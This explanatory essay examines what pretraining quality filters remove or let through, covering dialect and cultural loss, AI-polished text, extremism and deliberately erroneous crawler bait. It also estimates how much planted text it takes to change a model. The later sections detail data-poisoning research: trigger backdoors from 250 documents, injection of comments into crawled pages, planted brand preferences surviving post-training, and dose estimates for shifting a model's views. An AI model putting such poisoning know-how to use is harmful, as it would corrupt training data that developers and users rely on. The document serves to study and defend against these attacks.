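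Sabolčec and colleagues tested whether this harms a model's knowledge of other cultures, using INCLUDE, a benchmark of regional knowledge, and CulturalBench, a benchmark of cultural knowledge. Small models trained in Chinese, Japanese, French or Portuguese averaged 36.0% on INCLUDE with the exported FineWeb-Edu filter and 35.3% with Turki and colleagues' multilingual one. On CulturalBench, larger multilingual models scored 61.6% and 61.4% respectively. With a version of the filter that had learned the scores from English pages alone, the result was 59.3%, which suggests that training the filter on text from many languages helps.

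The INCLUDE result is fairly reassuring because the exported filter matched the multilingual filter, even though the multilingual filter's good examples included questions from INCLUDE itself. Multilingual models trained with the exported filter also did slightly better on INCLUDE than models trained without a quality classifier. The CulturalBench result is weaker evidence because those models had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens and used the filtered text only for the last 63 billion, less than 1% of the total. There was also no comparison with text selected without a quality classifier, so both filters could have removed the same cultural material. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that carrying a classifier across languages adds no bias of its own, "provided the base English classifier and embedding models are unbiased", but the audits of English filters give reasons to doubt that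 condition.

A filter's strictness may matter more than its origin. When Turki and colleagues kept the top 15% of French pages instead of the top 10%, the average score rose from 40.6% to 42.1%. The score on INCLUDE rose more, from 42.2% to 47.3%, so the stricter cut had probably removed regional knowledge.

Other work suggests that applying the same quality standard across languages can be useful, but can leave a different mix of topics in each. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) reports that filters that used language models' ratings of educational value did much better than rule-based filters across 35 languages. But *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that Romanian text filtered for quality contained much less science and more finance and food than English text filtered in the same way.

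### Whether benchmarks would register the loss

Developers can reply that filtering improves models, and that benchmark scores prove it. The scores do rise, but what they measure is limited. Wettig and colleagues used nine common benchmarks, which consist mainly of exam questions, science questions and short puzzles about everyday situations. These are some of their results, in per cent, for models with a billion parameters:

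| Benchmark | No quality classifier | FineWeb-Edu filter | Filter plus chosen topics and formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30.3 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 62.2 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 62.5 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 71.3 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 49.9 | 47.9 | 49.4 |
| Average of all nine | 51.6 | 54.2 | 56.2 |

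The educational filter raised the average score, but it lowered the scores for everyday events, practical tasks and social situations. In a separate analysis, Wettig and colleagues estimated which pages would help most with two benchmarks. For MMLU, these were pages on science, history and health. For HellaSwag, they were tutorials and pages on home and hobbies or fashion and beauty. Lucy and colleagues found that fashion, furniture and home pages are among those that filters remove most often. Some losses therefore show up in standard benchmarks, but a large gain in school science can hide them in the average.

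If filtering removed a dialect, benchmark scores would probably not show the loss. Deas and colleagues point out that language benchmarks, which draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, are unlikely to contain African American Language. A model could become much worse at understanding it while every benchmark score rose. Penedo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the tasks they used to design FineWeb2 do not measure bias or diversity and were not selected for cultural fit.

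The reply is also partly circular. Nait Saada and colleagues concluded that classifier filtering helps largely by making the training data resemble the benchmarks, so higher scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence that filtering removes nothing else of value. A better test would be to train identical models on filtered and unfiltered text, then measure how well each one understands African American speakers. The transcripts in *Data Caricatures* would suit this test. It should measure understanding rather than how well the models write in the dialect, since Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English.

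### Separate thresholds for each topic

If quality scores partly reflect topic, developers can compare each page only with others on the same topic. Suppose a corpus consists of 1,000 science pages with scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, and 1,000 home-repair pages with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. Removing every page that scores below 0.44 would cut the corpus by 40%, taking out 733 home-repair pages and 67 science pages. Removing the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic would take out 400 of each.

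The last column of the table shows results for a more elaborate version, in which Wettig and colleagues first decided how much text to take from each combination of topic and format, then used the filter to choose the best pages within each one. This raised the average benchmark score from 54.2% to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu's filter, and from 55.1% to 56.1% with DCLM's. Treating topics more fairly therefore need not lower benchmark scores.

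Ai2 applied Olmo 3's quality filter within each topic, which prevents the classifier from eliminating a whole subject. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers adopted Olmo 3's approach of repeating better pages more often. They also considered topic and format when choosing documents to train their quality classifier.

The remedy is partial because someone still has to decide how much of each topic to include. Wettig and colleagues and Ai2 both chose the amounts by optimising for benchmarks, so the share of a subject that no benchmark covers can still shrink. Separate thresholds for each topic also don't protect a dialect within a topic. If home-repair advice in African American Language scores lower than the same advice in mainstream English, it will still be among the 400 pages removed. Setting a separate threshold for the dialect would require a reliable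 way to recognise it, and the classifier that both audits of African American Language used was wrong about more than half of the texts that native speakers checked.

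## Whether filters notice falsehood, ideology or AI polish

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3's quality filter gives higher scores to accurate news. They used their replica of the filter to score about 9,900 articles from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated good for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets it rated poor. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).

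With this many articles, the test could have detected even a small difference. It measures the largest gap between the two groups in the share of articles below any one score. For samples of this size, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a largest gap of about two percentage points. The filter would therefore remove almost the same share of both groups wherever a developer set the cut-off.

The ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet also publishes accurate stories, so this is only indirect evidence about how the filter treats a particular false claim. But the filter only adds up word weights and cannot check claims, and an invented story in ordinary newspaper prose uses much the same words as a true one.

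The researchers also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning books. Non-fiction and novels scored well, while poetry and plays scored lower than even fan fiction. This test may make the filter look better than it is, because some of the books came from a collection that also supplied a third of the filter's examples of good text.

### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

These tests compared different texts, so style and content varied together. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tried to change only the style. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages as Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length.

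They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from the chip company Nvidia. All three imitate a language model's ratings of educational value, and all three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average:

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Just over 7% |
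| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that rose from a score of 2 or lower to at least 3. The paper's summary gives a figure of about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, so the range of 5% to 7% is more reliable than the order of the three classifiers.

In a separate test of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas. The rise could be large for a page with no educational content. A review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to pass after rounding. A classroom exercise on binary code, which already scored 4.17, hardly changed.

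Rewriting turned a rejection into an acceptance for 6% of pages. This could increase the accepted material by about two thirds, because FineWeb-Edu kept only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. The estimate is rough because it compares pages with tokens and ignores any pages that were accepted before rewriting but rejected afterwards.

The experiment shows that AI rewriting can raise a rejected text's score above the threshold, but not how often this would happen with manifestos. It used ordinary pages that had already passed FineWeb's rules, and its instructions asked for one particular style. If the harbour pilot simply asked a chatbot to improve *The Tidal Charter*, it might keep his refrain and first-person voice. The result could also depend on which part the chatbot rewrote, because the model underlying all three classifiers takes at most 512 tokens as input. Unless a developer split the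 manifesto into pieces, the score would reflect only about the first 4%.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the fault lay with the classifiers or the ratings they had learned from. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages using the criteria FineWeb's developers had given Llama. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, which suggests that the classifiers learned from inflated ratings.

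The gap may be smaller on the web as a whole. The researchers started with pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, then sampled evenly across Llama's range of ratings. High ratings are rare on the web, so the sample has an unusually large share of them, and some of those will be mistaken.

### Whether classifiers prefer AI prose

No known study has run quality filters on human and AI versions of the same fringe texts. The nearest comparison is *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers machine-generated text and code with deliberate errors.

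FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 it gave FineWeb pages. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of the text above its cut-off, compared with 11.2% of English pages from the raw crawl. The text's median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb pages.

All three results are what we would expect if filters favoured AI prose, and half of the good examples used to train DCLM's classifier were largely AI-written. But most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, while the web pages covered all kinds of subjects, so the classifiers may have given higher scores because of genre rather than AI authorship.

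Replacing the automatic ratings with human ones might not help. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators chose the human text only about half the time, and tended to prefer AI text when they could not tell which was which. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated readers rated AI writing produced from prompts alone above that of human authors, while 28 readers with a graduate arts degree strongly preferred the human writing. A classifier trained on ordinary readers' judgements could therefore also reward AI polish.

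### Deliberate errors

Zhang and colleagues checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found at least one defect in 68% of them. The defects included made-up facts, broken logic and calls to nonexistent software functions. The researchers then ran Poison Fountain's output through copies of four public curation pipelines.

StarCoder2, a pipeline for program code, passed 93.6% of the code, close to the 95.0% it passed from ordinary public repositories. In the hand-checked sample, 66.5% of the code documents were defective before filtering and 65.2% were defective after, so the pipeline barely reduced the share of defective documents.

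Results for text varied much more. These are the shares that passed each pipeline:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The low figures do not mean that a pipeline detected the errors, since genuine documentation did about as badly under DCLM and much worse under FineWeb. The raw crawl's figures are low partly because only 28.1% of it was in English.

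Very little of this material has reached a training corpus so far. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools and 4,353 from two sites run by the developer of a similar program, Iocaine. A single Common Crawl snapshot holds about two billion pages. Zhang and colleagues also searched two 2025 snapshots in FineWeb, with more than 443 million documents, and found one such page, from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless series of nonsense pages.

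Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those two snapshots, and the copy of FineWeb's pipeline passed 3.0% of the captured pages it was tried on. At that rate, about one of the 36 would pass, which matches the one page found. The rate is of the same order as the 5.5% of planted web comments that survived filtering in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Poison Fountain opened in December 2025, too late to appear in the version of FineWeb that the researchers searched. They did not train a model on any of this output, and their result for code matters only if someone uploads such code to public repositories.

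### Extremism and conspiracy theories

A filter could miss errors and still respond to ideology, since extremist writing often has a recognisable vocabulary. A direct test would score conspiracy theories, sermons and party tracts alongside mainstream texts of similar length and style, and compare how many of each pass. No known study has done this. Two audits instead measured how much extremist or conspiratorial text remained in corpora that developers had already filtered.

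In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. One of their categories, "ideological harm", covers misinformation, conspiracy theories and political radicalisation. They counted pages that promote such material separately from pages that discuss it neutrally, such as an article on why some people believe the earth is flat.

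| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Discuss it neutrally | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Contain harmful sexual material | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The filtered corpora had much less sexual material than the raw crawl, but two to three times the share of pages promoting ideological harm. The filters may not favour such pages, since removing other pages, such as shopping pages, raises the share of everything else. All three corpora had roughly three neutral pages on ideological harm for each page promoting it, so the filters seem to have raised the share of text on the subject without distinguishing promotion from discussion.

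The three samples contain different pages, so this is not a true before-and-after comparison. The labels are also imperfect. In a test on 491 pages labelled by experts, GPT-4o found only 57% of those promoting ideological harm, and 20% of the pages it put in that category did not belong there.

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremism in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, the earlier Ai2 corpus. Language models flagged documents that met any of three published definitions, and another model rechecked the results. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the flagged texts. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing, and six more contained hate speech. The rest included four news reports and one text that argued against extremism.

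From these results, they estimate that about one document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech. Dolma has roughly 5 billion documents apart from code, so that would be 2.5 million, or 250,000 if the estimate is ten times too high. They call the estimate a lower bound because they could not check for texts the models missed. It also depends heavily on one person's reading of 30 texts. Ai2 had already filtered Dolma, so its filters clearly let some extremist text through, but nobody knows what share they removed.

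None of the 30 texts promoted jihadism, although one news report was about a jihadist attack. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms may already have removed such material to comply with regulation. If so, a platform's moderators can affect the training data more than the developer's filters do, because a crawler cannot collect a deleted post.

### Toxicity filters and blocklists

Some developers screen for harmful content separately. The makers of the language model Salamandra used a perplexity-based score to remove harmful or adult web pages (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). But *What Are They Filtering Out?* found that developers have largely lost interest in such filters and rely on post-training to reduce harm. It also found that quality filters do not necessarily remove harmful content.

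Toxicity detectors are poorly suited to catching fringe writing. Perspective, a widely used detector, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one likely to make people leave a discussion. A courteous essay about a secret world government would probably pass. Mendu and colleagues found that Perspective caught only 51% of the harmful pages in their test set. They attribute this to its being trained mainly on hate, sexual content and bias.

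Blocklists filter pages by the site's address instead of the text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of about 4.6 million addresses. Around 4.5 million are adult sites, and 390 are in a category for hate and racism. None of the categories covers conspiracy theories or false information. The developers took some blogging platforms off the list because it was blocking thousands of harmless pages. They chose to filter by address because text-based filters can remove too much harmless writing.

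Even a strict blocklist removes very little text. The *FLUX* (2026) pipeline rejected every site in any category of a similar public list, which removed 0.26% of its tokens.

Nikolaev and Mattheis found that the extremist and hateful texts Mattheis identified all came from different sites. Most of the openly extremist sites, several of them personal blogs, had only one page in the sample. Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for organised harassment, had five, so blocking a few large sites would help somewhat, but a small site like the pilot's would not be blocked until someone listed it.

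### Partisan and religious writing

The evidence on religion is very limited. Lucy and colleagues found that the Gopher rules removed 16% of the pages of people who describe themselves as atheists, one of the lowest rates among 780 social roles. Counsellors and hypnotherapists had similar rates, probably because all three groups publish ordinary prose. The finding does not show whether filters treat arguments for God's existence differently from arguments against it.

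There is more evidence on partisan sites, but it concerns crawling rather than filtering. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked which of 3,668 news outlets ask OpenAI's crawler not to access their sites. Among outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly for accuracy, 55.4% do, compared with 3.7% of those with a low rating. By political position, 58.0% of neutral outlets do, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. A company that respects these requests therefore loses a larger share of accurate and neutral outlets than of inaccurate and partisan ones before any filter runs, unless it buys a licence.

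Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report that the share of FineWeb's tokens from "hyperpartisan" sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. The size of the increase is uncertain because they give considerably larger increases elsewhere in the paper. They do not claim that blocking caused the increase.

The label also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from the party registration of the Twitter users who shared links to a site. Phrases typical of the left-leaning group included "NIH grants" and "Yale student", so some of these sites are presumably universities, which few people would call fringe. Whether or not partisanship changed, the quality scores did not decline. The share of FineWeb text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier would accept rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

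### Checking where a page comes from

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers need to check either where documents come from or whether they are correct. Checking provenance can work well when the source is known. Reddit users had disclosed three of the sites whose output the researchers found in Common Crawl, so a developer who followed those discussions could have blocked them. But no post in the researchers' data disclosed the two Iocaine sites, which supplied 88.5% of the captured documents.

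Site ratings apply the same idea more broadly. A developer could use them to drop news outlets with a poor record for accuracy, or to repeat text from reliable ones to make up for those that block crawlers. But ratings exist for only a few thousand outlets, and the pilot's website is not one of them. Rejecting every unrated site would remove most personal writing along with the manifestos, but accepting them all would let *The Tidal Charter* through. PageRank did badly in DCLM's tests, so popularity is a poor substitute for a rating.

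A site's record also doesn't indicate how much of a page an AI wrote. Someone who has published sound articles for years can post a manifesto written by a chatbot on the same blog.

### Checking whether a page is correct

Zhang and colleagues found that simple automatic checks did not separate Poison Fountain's code from genuine code, although errors in code should be the easiest to catch because a computer can test a program. Nearly all of Poison Fountain's code was syntactically valid, and only 3.0% failed a check for missing software components, compared with 10.0% of The Stack, a collection of real code. Finding the errors would require running each program and knowing what it was supposed to do.

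Language models were not a good substitute for human checkers either. The researchers gave six models the same criteria as their human annotators. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92 on a similar scale. A stronger model might do better, but using one to read billions of pages would cost far more than running simple rules.

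Recent pipelines are designed to assess more than wording. *CuraWeb* (2026) acknowledges that rules cannot reliably identify logically inconsistent arguments, so its developers added a model that scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. They removed any document that fell short on one of the four, which reduced the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. None of the scores measures truth, so a clear and consistent case for lunar elections could do well on all of them.

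Mendu and colleagues built HarmFormer, a classifier meant to remove pages that promote harmful ideas and keep those that discuss them. It flagged 57% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled as promoting ideological harm, and 36% of the pages it flagged for this harm did not have that label. A developer who used it would therefore keep many harmful pages and lose some legitimate discussion. Mendu and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the filtered text to see whether the model's behaviour improves.

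People also disagree about what such a filter should remove. One of Nikolaev and Mattheis's models flagged 390 documents under the three definitions of extremism combined, and another flagged 1,262 from the same sample. Mattheis judged five of ten texts found with the British government's definition to be extremist. Another definition, which emphasises hostility between groups, yielded two extremist texts and more hate speech.

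A reliable fact-checker could assess only part of fringe writing, because much of it consists of proposals and values. It could correct the pilot's tide tables but could not determine whether governments should schedule elections by the moon. Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should remove extremist text or keep it with added context, and they tested neither option.

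## How much text it takes to change a model

Even if *The Tidal Charter* passes every filter, it will be a tiny part of the training data. How much that matters depends on the effect, because different effects need different amounts of text. A model might learn to say what a "moonclock" is, respond strangely whenever that word appears, or become more favourable to timing elections by the moon. The best-known figure, 250 documents, applies only to planted responses to a particular phrase.

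### Recalling a rare fact

How often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, according to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025). In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, with each person appearing between one and 256 times. Their small models, with about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Most of the learning happened between about 10 and 100 exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models with 360 million parameters needed more exposures to learn invented facts. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

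In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that larger models memorised text after fewer repetitions. They inserted biographies, book passages and test questions up to 256 times into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With 16 copies of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the text, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

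None of these numbers is a threshold. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents relevant to a fact usually helped a model learn the fact but did not guarantee that it would, and that removing those documents did not always prevent the model from learning it.

A model could therefore probably recall little of the harbour pilot's manifesto from a single copy. But the number of copies depends on the pipeline. A page that stays online for years could appear dozens of times in FineWeb, but at most seven times in Olmo 3's mix.

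### Reacting to a planted phrase

A backdoor is a hidden response that a model gives only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included planted documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. Planting 100 documents did not create a successful backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest one's.

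This is a poor guide to values because the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the planted documents are the only evidence of what should follow it. A model that learns to predict text will, very roughly, weigh a continuation by its share of the relevant evidence:

share of evidence = planted passages / (planted passages + competing passages)

For the trigger, the share is 250 / (250 + 0), or 100%. If 250 documents argue for lunar elections and 50,000 other passages state or assume that elections follow the ordinary calendar, the share is about 0.5%. A model can also learn a response to one phrase without changing anything else it does, whereas a change in outlook would have to affect its answers to many differently worded questions.

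Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened it.

### From web comments to training data

A preference between two brands is closer to a value than a trigger response is, because the corpus already contains other text about both brands. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the source of the 5.5% filter survival rate in the previous section, examines how text promoting such preferences could enter a corpus and how it affects a model.

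Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues considered comment sections, where people can add text to pages they do not own. They did not post anything on live sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through Olmo 3's text extraction and filters. Their estimate multiplies three rates:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Comments were detected on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with preserved comments then passed the rules, the English filter and the quality cut-off. An inserted comment could therefore reach the training data through about 0.13% of crawled pages, or roughly one in 750.

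The first rate is probably too high, since many comment sections require an account. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments had forms open to anyone, and using only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. The paper compares its 0.13% of pages crawled with Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents kept in Olmo 3's data, but the two percentages have different denominators.

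The last rate mostly reflects the surrounding pages rather than the inserted text, since pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%. A manifesto on its author's own site would skip the first stage, but its own prose would have to pass the filters.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase documents in the style of Wikipedia. A planted claim that one brand was better survived in 65.3% of 300 documents, while planted gibberish of the kind used for backdoors survived in about 1%. Rewriting can also raise a page's quality score.

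### How far the planted text shifted preferences

In the training experiments, Graf and colleagues planted short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and made the planted text 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then gave each model instruction tuning, a form of post-training that uses example conversations. None of these conversations contained the planted text.

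To measure a preference, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to two answers that were identical except that the brand names were swapped. Models trained without planted text favoured the chosen brand 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, averaged over the three pairs of brands:

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
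|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

In the largest base model, the lowest dose added 11.2 points, and a dose a hundred times as high added only 19.0. The highest dose had about the same effect at every model size, but the lowest dose affected large models much more than small ones.

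Instruction tuning removed most of the shift. At the highest dose, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. Some of what remained in the larger models may be due to chance, because the test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of brands. In the 709-million-parameter model, for example, the highest dose left a smaller effect than either lower dose.

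The planted text in the table was formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, unlike a manifesto. Graf and colleagues also tested passages without user and assistant labels at the highest dose. These shifted the base models about as much as the chats did, but after tuning, the largest model showed no shift towards the planted brand (−0.3 points).

### Whether the number or the share matters

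Souly found that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data. The table suggests that this also holds for preferences in these base models, with planted text measured in tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant more planted text for a larger model. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on slightly under 300,000 planted tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much planted text, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. In both comparisons, the effects were similar even though the share differed tenfold.

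However, larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could hide a dilution effect. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by training models of the same size on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with the same inserted texts. The models trained on the larger corpus memorised less. But when Souly and colleagues varied the amount of ordinary text fourfold for their two smallest models, the backdoors worked about equally well. Ordinary text probably dilutes planted text, but by less than you would expect from the percentages. No one has tested this on a corpus of trillions of tokens.

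### Whether a shift survives post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that planted text had a more lasting effect than Graf and colleagues did. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them planted. Some planted text promoted one product over another, and some promoted falsehoods, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They then trained the models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards the models still favoured the planted claims on questions that had not appeared in training.

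A gibberish backdoor also persisted through post-training, but one meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not. Zhang and colleagues tested lower doses only for the gibberish backdoor, which persisted at 0.001%. That result does not show that a change to a model's preferences would survive post-training at such a small dose.

Their planted preferences lasted better than Graf's, and more planted text does not explain why. They used about 100 million planted tokens for 100 comparisons, or about a million each if divided evenly. Graf's largest model trained on about 50 million tokens promoting a single brand and still lost most of the shift. The two groups used different post-training data, which may explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

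Leading companies do far more post-training than either group, which could remove more of an unwanted preference. But a preference could survive if none of the post-training examples concern its subject. For example, a developer is likely to include questions about political parties but very unlikely to include any about lunar elections.

### A dose calculation for manifestos

If a company trains on 10 trillion tokens, the lowest dose in Graf's experiments, 0.001%, would be 100 million tokens. That is about 67,000 manifestos of 1,500 tokens each, all much shorter than *The Tidal Charter*.

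More than that would have to be published, because crawlers miss some pages and filters remove others:

number published = share × corpus size / (tokens per manifesto × survival rate)

The survival rate is the proportion of published manifestos that enter the training data. Nobody has measured it, so the table uses two assumed rates. The lower one is the 5.5% that Graf and colleagues found for pages with comments.

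| Share of tokens | Manifestos in the corpus | Published, if 30% survive | Published, if 5.5% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 67,000 | 222,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.01% | 667,000 | 2.2 million | 12 million |
| 0.1% | 6.7 million | 22 million | 121 million |

For comparison, Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts while searching for spiral personas. If 1,000 accounts each published one manifesto a week, they would produce 52,000 in a year. At a survival rate of 5.5%, about 2,900 of these, totaling 4.3 million tokens, would enter the corpus. They would make up 0.00004% of it, far below any dose that Graf and colleagues tested.

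The conclusion is very different if the number of tokens matters rather than their share. Graf's largest base model shifted by 18.7 points after training on about 5.2 million planted tokens, not many more than those 2,900 manifestos would supply. However, those tokens came from 40 short passages about one pair of brands. If each passage was about 50 tokens long, the model trained on each one about 2,600 times. Manifestos cover many subjects and do not repeat one claim as often, so they would probably have a much weaker effect per token on any particular view.

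There is some evidence that 0.001% of the training data can change a model without a trigger or a brand. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added that proportion of medical misinformation. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A small share of a whole corpus can be a much larger share of the text on one medical subject.

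### What raises or lowers the dose

Repetition reduces the number of separate manifestos needed. If a pipeline like Olmo 3's repeated each one seven times, fewer than 10,000 would make up 0.001% of the corpus. Deduplication counters this, but it can miss altered copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined passages that occur 32 times in The Pile, an older open corpus, and found that 10% of them also had more than 32 near-duplicates. *Merlin* (2026) cites an estimate that a near-duplicate adds about 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

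Varied text may work better than copies for changing a model's beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter chat model on 40,000 AI-written documents for each false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents included invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The model applied many of the claims in tasks only indirectly related to them and defended them when another model argued against them. Training on paraphrases of a single description generalised less well. Spiral manifestos, which express the same themes in new words each time, resemble the more effective data.

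Whether false texts agree with one another also seems to matter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59% when the errors were random and 49% when they all followed one false rule. Home-made theories of physics that contradict one another might therefore partly cancel out, while manifestos with a shared doctrine would not. Mathematics problems are very different from manifestos, though, and the smaller models did not favor the correct solutions in either case.

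It takes more text to teach a model a claim when other training text contradicts that claim. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training existing models on true and false versions of 52 facts. When 10% of this text was false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. This rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and exceeded 55% only when at least 90% was false. The percentages of false text refer to the text about the disputed facts, not a whole corpus, so they are not comparable with Graf's doses. The models had also learned the correct answers earlier, which presumably made their answers harder to change.

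Prior knowledge also limited the results of Slocum and colleagues. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were much easier to dislodge than plausible ones. The same might be true of the pilot's claims about the tides, but his proposal to time elections by the moon is not a factual claim that basic science contradicts.

Finally, text has more effect late in training. Wei and colleagues found that the finished model had not retained texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when they inserted the same texts only in the last quarter than when they spread them throughout. A manifesto that scores high enough on quality to be included in midtraining, near the end of pretraining, could therefore have more influence than an identical one that appeared only in the main mix.

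### From brands to moral and political views

Changing a model's moral and political views probably takes a higher dose of planted text than changing its preferences between brands. Without planted text, Graf's models were close to indifferent between the brands, so there was little existing preference to overcome. The web contains far more argument about taxation or abortion than about whether Citroën is more comfortable than Renault. Companies also train their chatbots specifically on how to handle contested political questions.

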